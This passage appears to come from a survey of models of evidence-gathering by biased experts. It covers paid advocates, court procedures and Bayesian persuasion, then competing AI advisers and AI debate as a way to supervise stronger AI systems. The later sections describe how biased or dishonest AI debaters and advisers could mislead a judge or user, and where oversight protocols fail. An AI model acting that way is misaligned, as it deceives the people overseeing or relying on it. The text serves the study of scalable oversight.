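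Earlier auction experiments that Sheth describes gave mixed results. Forsythe and colleagues (1989) found that buyers learned during the experiment to assume the worst when sellers stayed silent, and full unravelling followed. Penczynski and Zhang (2017) found that competition between sellers increased disclosure, but buyers did not adjust their bids for the sellers' selective use of evidence and ended up no better off.

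## Paying advocates to search for evidence

The experts discussed so far already had their information. Often, someone must first gather it, perhaps by spending weeks going through files, and the decision maker has to pay for that work. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, found that hiring two advocates, each paid only when their own side prevails, can cost less than hiring one neutral investigator. Sometimes the advocates will also do work that no payment could get a neutral investigator to do.

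Suppose the minister can raise a programme's budget, cut it or leave it alone. There may be evidence of unmet need, which favours a rise, or of waste, which favours a cut, or both. Searching for each kind costs the investigator K, say £10,000 of effort, and succeeds with probability x. If the minister sees only one kind of evidence, she changes the budget accordingly. She leaves it alone if she sees neither kind, or if she sees both, because they cancel out.

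The decision maker can't observe whether an investigator has searched. She also can't write an enforceable contract that pays for evidence, because nobody can describe in advance what would count as evidence. Pay can depend only on her decision, which a court can verify.

### One neutral investigator

Say she promises a neutral investigator a sum w for any change and nothing if the budget stays the same. He plans to look for unmet need and is wondering whether to look for waste as well. If the first search fails, evidence of waste will bring a cut and earn him w. If the first search succeeds, evidence of waste will cancel the rise and cost him w. His expected gain from the second search is therefore

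x[(1 − x)w − xw] = x(1 − 2x)w

This has to be at least K, so w must be at least K/[x(1 − 2x)]. With x = 0.3, the minimum w is £83,333. He receives w when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 42% of the time, so his expected pay is £35,000, and the searches cost him £20,000.

Once x reaches 1/2, the second search is at least as likely to lose him the reward as to earn it, so he won't do it for any value of w. Paying him when the budget is unchanged doesn't help, because he could then collect the reward by doing nothing.

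### Two advocates

Now the minister hires the programme head to look for unmet need and pays him only if the budget rises. She hires the treasury official to look for waste and pays him only if it falls. The head is paid when he finds something and the official doesn't, which has probability x(1 − x). A reward of K/[x(1 − x)], or £47,619, therefore just covers his search cost on average, and the same reward covers the official's. Their combined expected pay is £20,000.

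The official may still find evidence that cancels out the head's. But the head can't prevent this by searching less, whereas the neutral investigator could protect his first discovery by not looking for a second.

| Chance x that a search succeeds | Expected pay, one neutral investigator | Expected pay, two advocates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | £22,500 | £20,000 |
| 0.2 | £26,667 | £20,000 |
| 0.3 | £35,000 | £20,000 |
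| 0.4 | £60,000 | £20,000 |
| 0.5 or more | no payment works | £20,000 |

The calculation assumes that investigators are risk neutral, that the minister cannot fine them and, for now, that they can neither forge nor hide evidence. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out these assumptions when it restates the model. The chance x is α, the chance that there is anything to find, multiplied by q, the chance that a search finds it if there is. With α = 0.6 and q = 0.5, x is 0.3.

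The minister's rule must also be the best one for her. A failed search for waste does not prove that there is none. With these numbers, the chance that waste exists falls only from 60% to 43%. If she has evidence of unmet need alone, raising the budget is right only if

0.57 × (loss from wrongly leaving it alone) > 0.43 × (loss from wrongly changing it)

She must therefore dislike inertia at least three quarters as much as needless change. She should also leave the budget alone when she has no evidence, and she will want to if changing it in the wrong direction is more than twice as bad as inertia.

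This result depends on the restriction on pay. If the minister could pay for each piece of evidence, one neutral investigator would do both searches for £33,333 per piece, again at an expected cost of £20,000.

### Advocates who care about the result

The official in the example has no views of his own and wants only the money. *Partisan Advocates* (Kim 2014) finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially as advocates. It also extends the theory to contracts that depend on the information provided as well as the decision.

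A partisan is cheaper to pay because he already wants the result. Suppose the official values each step down, from a rise to no change or from no change to a cut, at £20,000. If he finds waste, the budget moves one step down whatever the head has found. With x = 0.3, a search is worth £6,000 to him before any payment, so he needs a reward of only £19,048 for a cut. If he valued each step at £33,333, he would search without payment.

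A single partisan could also investigate both sides. In *Three Stories on Influence*, Herlem (2017) compares this arrangement with two competing advocates when the decision maker is more uncertain about one aspect of the decision than about another. He finds that two advocates are better when this difference in uncertainty is large.

### Advocates as a check on the decision maker

Dewatripont and Tirole's second argument for advocates is that an advocate who loses will appeal against a bad decision. Suppose the only evidence is of unmet need, but the minister dislikes the programme and cuts its budget anyway. The neutral investigator is paid the same whether the budget is cut or raised, so he has no reason to protest. The programme head has lost £47,619, so he will complain to the cabinet.

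However, the cheapest contract doesn't always produce an appeal. If there is evidence on both sides and the minister raises the budget anyway, the official earns nothing whether or not the increase stands. He will appeal only if he is a partisan or if somebody rewards him for a successful appeal.

In *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, Palumbo (2000) uses the parties' supervision of the judge to explain why the two main legal traditions tend to differ in both their rules and their procedures. Common law gives judges wide discretion, which they may abuse, so it makes sense to leave the evidence to opposed parties who will object. Civil law restricts the judge with a code, which leaves less abuse to guard against, so the system can use a neutral investigator who reports everything. Relying on opposed parties leads to manipulated evidence, while the code sometimes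 forces a decision that doesn't suit the case. Opposed parties are the better choice when a search is likely to succeed, since the other side will probably find what one side hides.

### What advocates do with unwelcome evidence

While looking for waste, the official may find evidence of unmet need. A neutral investigator who could not hide this evidence would report it, but the official will conceal it. If the head has found nothing, the budget stays the same when it should have risen. Advocacy therefore leaves too many policies unchanged when advocates can conceal evidence. They can also garble it, for example by hiding a damaging figure among irrelevant ones.

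A neutral investigator whose pay depends on the decision will also hide evidence if he can. When he finds evidence on both sides, he will show only one piece and collect w for the change. With x = 0.3 this happens 9% of the time. Hiding evidence also makes him cheaper, because finding a second piece no longer loses him the reward. A reward of £47,619 is then enough to make him do both searches, and his expected pay falls from £35,000 to about £24,300. He will even work when x is above 1/2, though a minister who sees one piece of evidence then has good reason to suspect that he is hiding another.

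In *Investment in Concealable Information*, Xu and Suen (2012) find a more general link between hiding evidence and searching for it. The builder in the earlier example gains one point for each percentage point of probability that the regulator assigns to his bridge being safe. If he must publish every test, he has no reason to pay for one, because a test can raise or lower her estimate but on average leaves it unchanged. He will pay only if he can hide bad results. The more freedom he has to hide them, the more he tests, and the more suspicious she becomes when he shows nothing. Xu and Suen find that greater freedom to hide results can lead to more disclosure, because this suspicion makes hiding less attractive.

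An investigator can profit from search even when every result is public, if he decides when to stop. Brocas and Carrillo study this form of control in *A Theory of Influence*. Suppose the regulator thinks the bridge has a one-in-three chance of being safe and will approve it if that chance reaches one in two. The builder pays for small public tests until the regulator's estimate reaches one half, then stops. If tests cost him almost nothing, he succeeds two thirds of the time, because her final estimates must average one third. If she knew the truth, she would reject most such bridges.

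### Searching one after the other

Beniers and colleagues point out that budget negotiations in most European countries start with the spending ministry making its case for more money, after which the finance ministry looks for cuts. They explain this order by extending Dewatripont and Tirole's model to two rounds of search.

Suppose the head and the official can each search in both rounds, at £10,000 a round. Each has a 30% chance of success in the first round. If he finds nothing, his chance in the second is 21%, because the first failure makes it more likely that there is nothing to find. If the head succeeds in the first round, the official can no longer bring about a cut, and he will keep looking only if the minister also pays him £46,667 for an unchanged budget. But he may now collect that sum without searching, so his reward for a cut has to rise to £93,333. Each advocate expects to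 receive £46,667 for work that costs him £17,000 on average.

The minister can't avoid this by offering new contracts after the first round, because both advocates would foresee the better terms and do no work until the second round.

If the head searches in the first round and the official in the second, the minister can set the official's terms after she learns what the head has found. She pays the official for an unchanged budget if the head has succeeded and for a cut if the head has failed. Either way, a reward of £33,333 is enough, and neither advocate earns more than his search costs. But each side gets only one search, unless the minister is willing to wait.

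| Arrangement | Rounds | Chance of finding evidence for each cause | Pay beyond the cost of searching, both advocates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both search in both rounds | 2 | 45% | £59,333 |
| One searches, then the other | 2 | 30% | nothing |
| One searches twice, then the other twice | 4 | 45% | £8,000 |

The last £8,000 remains because a reward that keeps an advocate going after a failed search overpays him if he succeeds at once.

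Taking turns also saves work when the decision is yes or no. Beniers and colleagues describe a model by Rotemberg and Saloner (1995) in which a firm is inclined to expand its existing production. The sales department first looks for evidence in favour of a new product, and the production department needs to search only if sales finds some.

### When each expert leaves the work to the other

Sometimes nobody can set the experts' pay. Lobbies and companies search at their own expense to influence the decision, and adding a second expert can then give the first less reason to search. In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) show that when experts' payoffs rise in proportion to the decision maker's belief, each expert searches less if the other searches more, whether they are allies or opponents.

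In the bridge example, the regulator starts with a 50% estimate that the bridge is safe. A test has an 80% chance of settling the question, and whoever pays for it can hide the result. If the regulator expects the builder to run the test and he shows nothing, her estimate falls to 17%. Proof that the bridge is safe would leave her estimate 83 points higher than that. The test has a 40% chance of producing this proof, so it is worth 33 points to the builder on average.

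Suppose a campaigner who wants the bridge closed will also run a test. If neither shows the regulator anything, the regulator's estimate is 50%, because the campaigner's silence suggests that the bridge is safe and the builder's silence suggests equally strongly that it is not. The builder's test is now worth only 20 points to him. If it costs the equivalent of 25 points, he would run it if he were the only expert, but not if he expects the campaigner to run one too.

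The effect is stronger when the other expert is an ally. If an architect who also wants approval is certain to run a test, the builder's own test is worth less than 8 points, because it matters only when the architect's fails to produce proof. Now suppose that running a test reduces an expert's payoff by 18 points. A builder who is the only expert still runs the test, and the regulator receives proof that a safe bridge is safe 80% of the time. With the architect also present, there is an equilibrium in which each tests with a probability of about 47% and hopes that the other will do it. The regulator then receives proof only 61% of the time, and her expected squared error rises from 0.083 to 0.141.

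This example also has an equilibrium in which one expert always tests and the other never does, which leaves her no worse off than with one expert. The harm comes from uncertainty about whose job it is to test, and assigning the job would remove that uncertainty. The 2017 paper concludes more broadly that a decision maker may prefer to ask just one biased expert even when others are available, including experts with the opposite bias. Dewatripont and Tirole's minister avoids the problem by assigning each advocate his own question and setting his pay to cover the search.

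### Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

Courts can either leave the evidence to the parties (the adversarial procedure) or have the judge investigate (the inquisitorial procedure). Shin's comparison favoured the adversarial procedure, but it took the parties' information as given. Models in which gathering evidence takes effort or money favour neither procedure as clearly.

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) treats adversarial and inquisitorial procedures as two ways of estimating a quantity. An adversarial court sees the most favourable evidence from each side, while an ideal inquisitor averages all the evidence. Kobayashi and Froeb find that neither method is always better.

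The case of the leaking roof shows how this can happen. Suppose there are ten independent estimates of the repair cost. The customer shows the judge the highest, the builder shows her the lowest, and she takes the midpoint. If the estimates spread evenly between fixed limits on either side of the true cost, her typical error is about a third smaller than if she averaged all ten, because the extremes reveal where the limits are. If the errors follow a bell curve, her typical error is about a third larger, because the extremes then mostly reflect chance.

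Parties may also falsify evidence at a cost. In Emons and Fluet's *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, at most one party testifies. A party testifies when the evidence strongly favours it, and neither thinks testifying is worth the expense when the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected. The paper gives conditions under which the adversarial or the inquisitorial procedure is better.

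Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost than the inquisitorial procedure. But because the parties pay for their own investigations, the amount of investigation depends largely on what they can afford, which can produce large inequalities and the wrong level of justice. The inquisitorial procedure can be better overall because the state controls all the spending. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates don't have this problem, since the minister chooses what each of them earns.

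### Search in the laboratory

*Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, tested how adversaries search when all the evidence is public. Two participants with opposed interests could each pay for information about an unknown state before a decision maker chose. In theory, when searching becomes more expensive for one adversary, he collects less evidence and his opponent collects more.

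The participants behaved much as predicted, searching more when their own cost was low and when their opponent's was high. About 15% of their choices were mistakes, and they were much more prone to search too much (39%) than too little (8%). They also cut back gradually around the point where the theory predicts an abrupt stop. They learned little over 40 matches. The tendency to search too much benefits a decision maker who gets the evidence free, but is less beneficial for a society that bears the adversaries' costs.

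This experiment did not include a neutral investigator. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) directly compared whether the relevant facts came out and whether decisions were accurate under the two procedures. Participants started with a dispute already in progress, so the comparison leaves out how each procedure affects the number of disputes, the cost of trials and the chance of settlement. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000) used data of this kind to test Shin's prediction that the procedures lead to systematically different decisions when the decisive facts stay hidden.

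## Experts who commit in advance to what they will reveal

An expert who cannot hide a result may still be able to choose which test to run. In a model that Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011 and called Bayesian persuasion, the expert must choose the test before anyone knows how it will turn out, and everyone sees the result.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a court where two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is more likely than innocence and otherwise acquits. Without evidence she convicts everyone, which is the right verdict two thirds of the time. The prosecutor gains only from convictions, so he chooses a test that reveals nothing.

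The defence lawyer gains only from acquittals. He chooses a test that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. Half of the defendants it clears are innocent, so the judge acquits them all, and two thirds of defendants go free. She is still right only two thirds of the time. She relies on the result because the lawyer cannot alter it. If he could, he would report that every defendant had passed, and she would ignore him.

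### Several experts who can all commit

Gentzkow and Kamenica, and later Li and Norman, extended the model to several experts. If two experts both disclose everything, neither can change what the decision maker learns, so full disclosure is an equilibrium. There may be other equilibria in which she learns less.

If each lawyer can always order a further test, the judge ends up learning the truth, because any remaining doubt gives one side a reason to test further. Suppose the evidence leaves her 80% sure that certain defendants are guilty, so she convicts them. The defence lawyer can add a test that proves 60% of them guilty and leaves her 50% sure about the rest, whom she then acquits. If she is only 40% sure and acquits, the prosecutor can add a test that clears a third of the defendants and leaves her 60% sure about the others, whom she then convicts. But if each lawyer ignores the other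 and chooses the test that would be best if he were alone, the judge learns only the result of the defence lawyer's test, and she is no better off than with no evidence.

Collina and colleagues cite a more general result by Ravindran and Cui (2020). When experts' interests are exactly opposed and a further condition holds, every equilibrium reveals the state. That condition can hold only if the decision maker has a different best action in every state. For example, if the judge can only convict or acquit, neither lawyer has a reason to reveal how a guilty defendant committed the crime.

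Competition need not make experts reveal less, even when their interests are not opposed. Suppose they would reveal more by acting together than they do in equilibrium, and would gain in total. Then at least one of them would gain individually. If that expert can add the missing information by running a test himself, he will, so the original outcome was not an equilibrium. This argument applies only when one outcome contains all the information in the other and more.

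It also fails if no expert can supply the missing information alone. Suppose one expert has an encrypted ledger and the other has the key. Both might want the judge to read the ledger, but neither gains by handing over what he has if the other doesn't, so in one equilibrium she learns nothing.

When experts choose in turn, adding another expert can reduce how much the decision maker learns. Suppose a patient has illness A, B or C, each equally likely. A drug company earns 8 points if the doctor prescribes its general drug, 10 if she prescribes its special drug for A or for B, and nothing if she orders surgery. The company can pay for a blood test that shows whether the illness is A. If the test rules out A, the doctor prescribes the drug for B, so the company earns 10 either way and pays for the test. Now add a hospital that profits from surgery for C. Once the blood test has ruled out A,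 the hospital can pay for a scan that separates B from C. The company would then expect only 6.7 points from the blood test, because it earns nothing if the scan shows C. It therefore doesn't pay for the test, and the doctor prescribes the general drug without learning anything about the illness.

### AI advisers with different biases

A company that deploys an AI adviser also commits, in a sense, because it fixes how the adviser will respond before the user asks anything. Collina and colleagues model several companies doing this at the same time. The user learns how each adviser behaves and then makes the best use of the advisers. Each company cares about what she finally does, but none shares her aims exactly.

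Suppose a doctor must prescribe drug A or drug B. Drug A is better for 60% of patients, and drug B is better for the other 40%. The better drug is worth 10 points of health and the worse one 6. The maker of each drug offers an AI adviser that can identify which drug is better for a patient. Each company values the patient's health as the doctor does, but also gets 6 points when she prescribes its own drug, so it would like every patient to get that drug.

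| What the doctor learns | Patient's health | Payoff to A's maker | Payoff to B's maker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, so she always prescribes A | 8.4 | 14.4 | 8.4 |
| The result of the test that suits B's maker best | 8.4 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| Which drug each patient needs | 10 | 13.6 | 12.4 |

In the second row, B's adviser recommends B for every patient who needs it and for two thirds of those who need A. Half of the patients who get this recommendation need B, so the doctor has no reason to overrule it.

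Suppose she tries out both advisers and uses the one that is better for her patients. If she is learning nothing, B's maker can raise its payoff from 8.4 to 12.4 by deploying a fully honest adviser, which she will then choose. If she is using the test that suits B's maker, A's maker can raise its payoff from 9.6 to 13.6 in the same way.

The same reasoning rules out every outcome short of full honesty. Whichever drug the doctor prescribes, exactly one company gets the bonus, so the average of the two companies' payoffs is always the patient's health plus 3. Full honesty would improve the patient's health and so raise this average, which means at least one company would gain. Either company can bring about full honesty alone.

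The general condition is that some weighted average of the companies' payoffs comes close to the user's own. For every action a and state y,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

where u is the user's payoff, the Uᵢ are the companies' payoffs, the weights wᵢ are not negative and add up to 1, and c is a constant. Geometrically, her payoff lies in or near the convex hull of theirs, the set of all their weighted averages. In the example, both weights are 1/2, c is −3 and ε is zero. Nobody needs to know the weights, because the proofs require only that they exist.

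### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three theorems comparing the user's payoff with what she would get from an ideal adviser that shared her aims. All three hold in every equilibrium, whereas cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the user learns nothing from the advice. The results differ because here the user can see when a company has switched to an honest adviser.

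In the first theorem, the user consults all the advisers and loses at most 2ε. This bound requires that an ideal adviser could lead her to the best decision given everything that she and the advisers know, for example by passing on all its information. Without this condition, she might combine an honest adviser's answers with the others', and the outcome could depend on which company had become honest. The proof works only if the outcome is the same whichever company becomes honest.

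The second theorem requires only that an ideal adviser could give her approximately correct estimates of how good each action is. But she has to follow a fixed routine, in which she truthfully reports her current estimates in each round of conversation, then usually, but not always, chooses the action that looks best. The theorem also assumes that her information and the advisers' are substitutes, so that either is worth less to someone who already has the other. The guaranteed loss then shrinks towards 2ε as the conversation gets longer and her choices get more precise. However, the bound is very loose. With only two possible actions, guaranteeing estimates within 0.1 of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 99% probability would take 600 trillion rounds. Real conversations might converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

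In the third theorem, the user tries out all the advisers and then uses only the best one, as in the example with two drugs. She again loses at most 2ε, with no further assumption about what anyone knows. Because she ignores the other advisers, it does not matter which company becomes honest. Collina and colleagues compare this with work by Gradwohl and colleagues (2022), in which a decision maker also chooses one of several experts and competition can make them fully informative. The result of Gradwohl and colleagues depends on each expert having some chance of sharing her aims exactly, which the convex-hull condition does not require.

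### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted combinations of AI systems' judgements come closer to a person's than any single system's. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios after being prompted to answer like an everyday person, and these scores represented the user's values. The same model then scored the scenarios under 100 rephrased prompts to represent 100 imperfect advisers. The best weighted combination had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser's. In a similar experiment with average human ratings of films, the reduction was about 75%, or 71% when the weights had to add up to 1.

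The simple average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single adviser. If each adviser's errors were independent and centred on the user's values, the simple average of 100 advisers should have been very accurate. The film advisers therefore seem to have shared some of their errors, although suitable weights could still correct much of this. Prompts for six personas, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, gave similar results.

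A third test used OpinionQA, a set of US survey questions with answers from people and nine language models. The test used 50 randomly chosen respondents on each of four panels of questions. The best weighted combination of the models, with no negative weights, matched a person's answers more closely than the best single model did.

These tests concern only the convex-hull condition. To study what companies would do, Collina and colleagues computed equilibria of small games with up to six advisers. The user always got at least the payoff that the theory guarantees, and often more. In most cases, adding a second adviser gave a significant improvement. According to the ICML 2026 abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition does not always help when the condition fails.

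### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

Collina and colleagues defend the assumption of commitment by pointing out that models are expensive to train and that companies deploy them with fixed weights, so users can learn how a model behaves. They accept that cheap talk may describe AI agents better as the agents retain more information between sessions and change over time.

Even if a model's weights are fixed, the commitment may be weaker than the theorems require. The doctor has to know how an adviser treats every kind of patient, including rare ones, before a switch to honesty can win her over. A company can also change a model's instructions without retraining it. If she can't detect this, she has no more reason to trust the company's promise of honesty than the minister had to trust the adviser's.

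The evidence that users' aims lie within the convex hull is also indirect, because a model's survey answers are weak evidence of what its maker wants users to buy or do. Collina and colleagues offer a second justification, which applies when companies sincerely try to match the user's aims but make independent errors. With enough companies, the errors average out. For 10 actions and 100 states, their formula shows that 530 independent advisers are enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability. Fewer might be enough, but 530 is far more than the number of companies that train leading models.

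The bonuses in the drug example cancel out completely only because the doctor must prescribe one of the two drugs. If she can also prescribe nothing, both companies are biased against that choice, and the theorems guarantee less. Competition may still help, because each company would rather she prescribe nothing than prescribe the rival's drug to a patient who doesn't need it.

Competition doesn't help if the companies' biases are identical. Suppose each company's payoff is the patient's health plus 6 points if the doctor prescribes any company's drug. Half of the patients need a drug, which raises their health from 2 to 10. The others have 10 points of health without a drug and 8 with one. A doctor who can't tell them apart prescribes a drug for everyone, so average health is 9 and each company gets 15. If a company deployed an honest adviser, average health would rise to 10, but the company's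 payoff would fall to 13. No company has a reason to do this, so the doctor would learn no more from a hundred companies' advisers than from one company's.

### Many users

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* models a single user. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend the model to many users with different aims, each of whom chooses one adviser. Their results depend on whether a company can offer each user a different adviser.

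Suppose two doctors must each either find the one treatment in a hundred that works or refer the patient to a hospital. A doctor gets 10 points for finding the treatment and 1 point for a referral, so a doctor who knows nothing refers the patient. Company 1 gets 1 point if Doctor 1 finds the treatment and 2 points if Doctor 2 makes a referral. Company 2 has the same interests with the doctors reversed.

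If each company must offer the same adviser to everyone, it can inform both doctors or neither. Informing both would earn a company 1 point, while silence earns it 2, so in one equilibrium neither adviser gives useful information. If the companies can personalise their advisers, Company 1 gains by informing Doctor 1 alone, and Company 2 by informing Doctor 2. Both doctors then find the treatment, and each company earns 1 point instead of 2. Collina and colleagues compare this with a classic result on pricing, in which firms that can charge each customer a different price compete away their profits.

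Their theorem for personalised advisers assumes that each company's payoff is approximately a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and that each user's payoff is close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. Under these conditions, each user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with an ideal adviser who knew only what every relevant company knows. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that users will hear about a side effect that only one company knows about.

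When everyone gets the same adviser, Collina and colleagues need a stronger condition. Each company's payoff must be close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs, and each user's payoff must have some weight in at least one company's sum. The guarantee then holds if an adviser can disclose everything it knows. It also holds, with some loss, if the adviser can use the first round of conversation to ask who the user is. Users have no reason to lie, because the adviser gives each type of user the conversation that is best for that type.

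When users share a common adviser, new users can undo the guarantee for existing ones. In one example, a user gets a payoff of 1 from an honest adviser. Then a second user arrives, and the company would rather keep this user ignorant. It therefore makes the common adviser uninformative, and the first user's payoff falls to 2/3. With personalised advisers, existing users keep their guarantee no matter who arrives.

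Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users. The error was roughly 30–40% larger for the stronger condition. The guarantee for a common adviser also multiplies this error by a factor that depends on how little the companies care about a group. With a single model, the factor for the worst-served group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000, depending on the model. Adding one or two models reduced it by orders of magnitude. The reported errors are averages, but the theorems depend on the worst case.

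### Cross-checking as a substitute for commitment

A second expert can also make persuasion possible when experts cannot commit to what they will reveal, and the experts may get most of the benefit. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) studies two experts with identical interests. Each publicly chooses a test, sees its result privately and can then report anything he likes. In one equilibrium, both choose the test that a single expert would choose if he could commit, and both report its result honestly.

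In their example, the decision maker starts with a 45% belief that a claim is true. The experts' preferred test moves her belief to either 30% or 60%, and she takes a different action in each case. After either result, an expert would prefer the action she takes after the other result, so a single expert would lie. If two experts see the same result and one lies, their reports disagree. She does not know who lied, but she can settle on a belief of 40% and choose an action that is worse for both experts than the one she would have taken if both had been honest, whichever result they saw.

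This response is much easier to justify than the minister's zero budget, because 40% lies between the two honest possibilities. Atakan and colleagues prove that such a response always exists when the experts choose the test that suits them best. Roughly, if every belief between the honest ones led to an action that tempted an expert to lie, a test that produced one of those beliefs would have suited the experts better. The proof does not cover every test. In the example, the experts would no longer report honestly if the test revealed the truth completely, because the decision maker's best action would then be the worst one for them.

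She may gain nothing from the experts' preferred test. In a second example, she again starts at 45%, and she would change her action only if her belief fell below 30% or rose above 60%. The experts choose a test that moves her belief exactly to one of those limits, where her original action would have served her just as well. But in another equilibrium, the test moves her belief to 20% or 80%, and she is better off. Atakan and colleagues show that if the experts would gain from persuasion, then for almost every starting belief there is some equilibrium in which she gains too, as long as none of her actions is redundant.

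Before they learn the need, the two programme heads want the minister to be as well informed as possible, so they prefer the test that reveals the need exactly. The theorem also covers experts with different interests if one expert's preferences lie between the other's and the decision maker's, as they do for these two heads.

The experts have to see the same result, since otherwise honest reports would sometimes disagree. They also have to report without coordinating. In the first example, after either result, both experts would prefer the action that the decision maker takes after the other result. If they could agree to give the same false report, the decision maker would believe them.

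## Debate before a judge who can check only small steps

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, decides which answer is right. Developers train each system as an advocate, rewarding it only when the judge accepts its answer. Each debater then has reason to attack the weak points in the other's argument, until they are disputing something simple enough for the judge to settle without help.

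### Finding a false total in ten steps

Suppose an auditor must decide what 1,024 payments add up to. System A's answer is £5,000,000, and System B's is £4,990,000, which is correct. The auditor has the full list, but she has time for only a few additions and can look up only one payment.

The auditor asks A for the total of the first 512 payments and the total of the last 512. The two figures have to add up to A's false total of £5,000,000, so at least one of them is false. B has added up the payments and points to a false figure. A must then split that half into two totals of 256 payments each, and B again points to a false one. After ten halvings, A has committed to a false amount for a single payment, and the auditor looks it up. She has done ten additions instead of 1,023.

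A must have an error somewhere, though it can choose where. If its total had been correct, it could have given correct figures at every step, and B could only have led the auditor to a payment that matched.

The method extends to much harder questions if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues showed that it then covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that this result requires B to work out for itself which of A's sub-claims are false.

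### Why the auditor needs no theory of motives

The auditor, unlike the minister weighing a rebuttal in cheap talk, can ignore motives because the debate ends with a claim she can check. She is more like the judge in the leaking-roof case, where a surveyor could disprove a false figure.

That judge could draw any conclusion that followed from the evidence she saw, as decision makers in economic models usually can. The auditor has all the evidence from the start but can't do all the reasoning. Everything the debaters tell her is already on her list, so B helps only by showing her where to look.

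The judge also doesn't have to find experts with suitable biases, since the developers create the opposition when they decide what to reward. The method still depends on the debaters actually having opposing interests. If B wanted the judge to accept the false total, it could point to a correct half-total every time.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

B could expose the false total because it could add up the payments. But a debater may sometimes be unable to find the flaw in an argument, even when it knows the conclusion is false. Barnes described this difficulty in 2020, and it became known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

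Suppose A argues that a bridge is safe because each of its 1,000 welds will hold. B has good reasons to think the bridge is unsafe, but they are too technical for the judge to follow, and B doesn't know which weld is bad. The judge can have one weld tested. If only one is bad, B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it, and A may not know where it is either.

The judge can't conclude much when the weld B names turns out to be sound, because this would almost always happen whether or not the bridge was safe. But if she rejected every argument with so many parts, she would also reject many correct ones.

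Researchers have responded by restricting the arguments that debaters may use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate, which works for debaters with limited computing power but covers fewer problems. In 2025 they introduced prover-estimator debate, which avoids obfuscated arguments when a claim has a stable decomposition, meaning that small errors in its sub-claims would not overturn it. According to Li and colleagues, the 2025 protocol has two weaknesses: it guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and the strategy that defeats a dishonest debater may depend in complicated ways on what that debater does.

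### Arguments that can survive a few errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* covers the same class of problems and removes both weaknesses. Its main example is a claim that counts as true if most published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and A says 66 support the claim.

If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so A has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Even without knowing which papers those are, B can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding a misreported one.

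If A had said that only 50 papers supported the claim, one misreported paper would make it false, and B's chance could be as low as 2%. The protocol therefore lets B object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and A loses if B is right.

Li and colleagues measure this using fractional block sensitivity, ρ. They give each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, a weight of 1/17 on each is enough, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

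B picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If A's conclusion is false, correcting all of A's false sub-claims would overturn the conclusion, so those sub-claims have a total weight of at least 1. B therefore picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

A must then break that sub-claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats over d levels until the judge can answer the question herself. If A's original claim is false, she catches it with probability at least

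(1/ρ)ᵈ

With three levels and a sensitivity limit of 4, one debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. Repeating the debate 293 times raises that chance to 99%. By comparison, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements if there were 99 sub-claims at every level.

An honest A never loses, whatever B does. If A makes a false claim, B can almost certainly expose it by following the sampling rule, provided the debate is repeated often enough. Honesty is therefore each debater's best strategy regardless of what the other does, and this guarantee holds for every individual question.

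The protocol rules out arguments in which every part has to be right. The case for the bridge has a sensitivity of 1,000, so A would lose even if all the welds were sound. A would need an argument that can tolerate some errors, such as that the bridge will stand unless more than 100 welds fail. The sensitivity is then 1,000/101, or about 10, and if the bridge would fall, B has at least a 10% chance of finding a bad weld by picking one at random.

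The protocol also can't help an auditor if the debaters can't add. Each total depends on two half-totals, so the sensitivity is 2 at each of ten levels, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 overall. If B chose between half-totals at random, it would reach a false payment only as often as the auditor would by checking the list at random.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only use of the human judge is to ask her questions. When an argument has d levels and every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker with an error rate of ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ answers from her. For three levels, a sensitivity of 4 and an error rate of 10%, that is 52 answers. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and has an honest B to help. The proof assumes that no two branches of the argument end in the same question.

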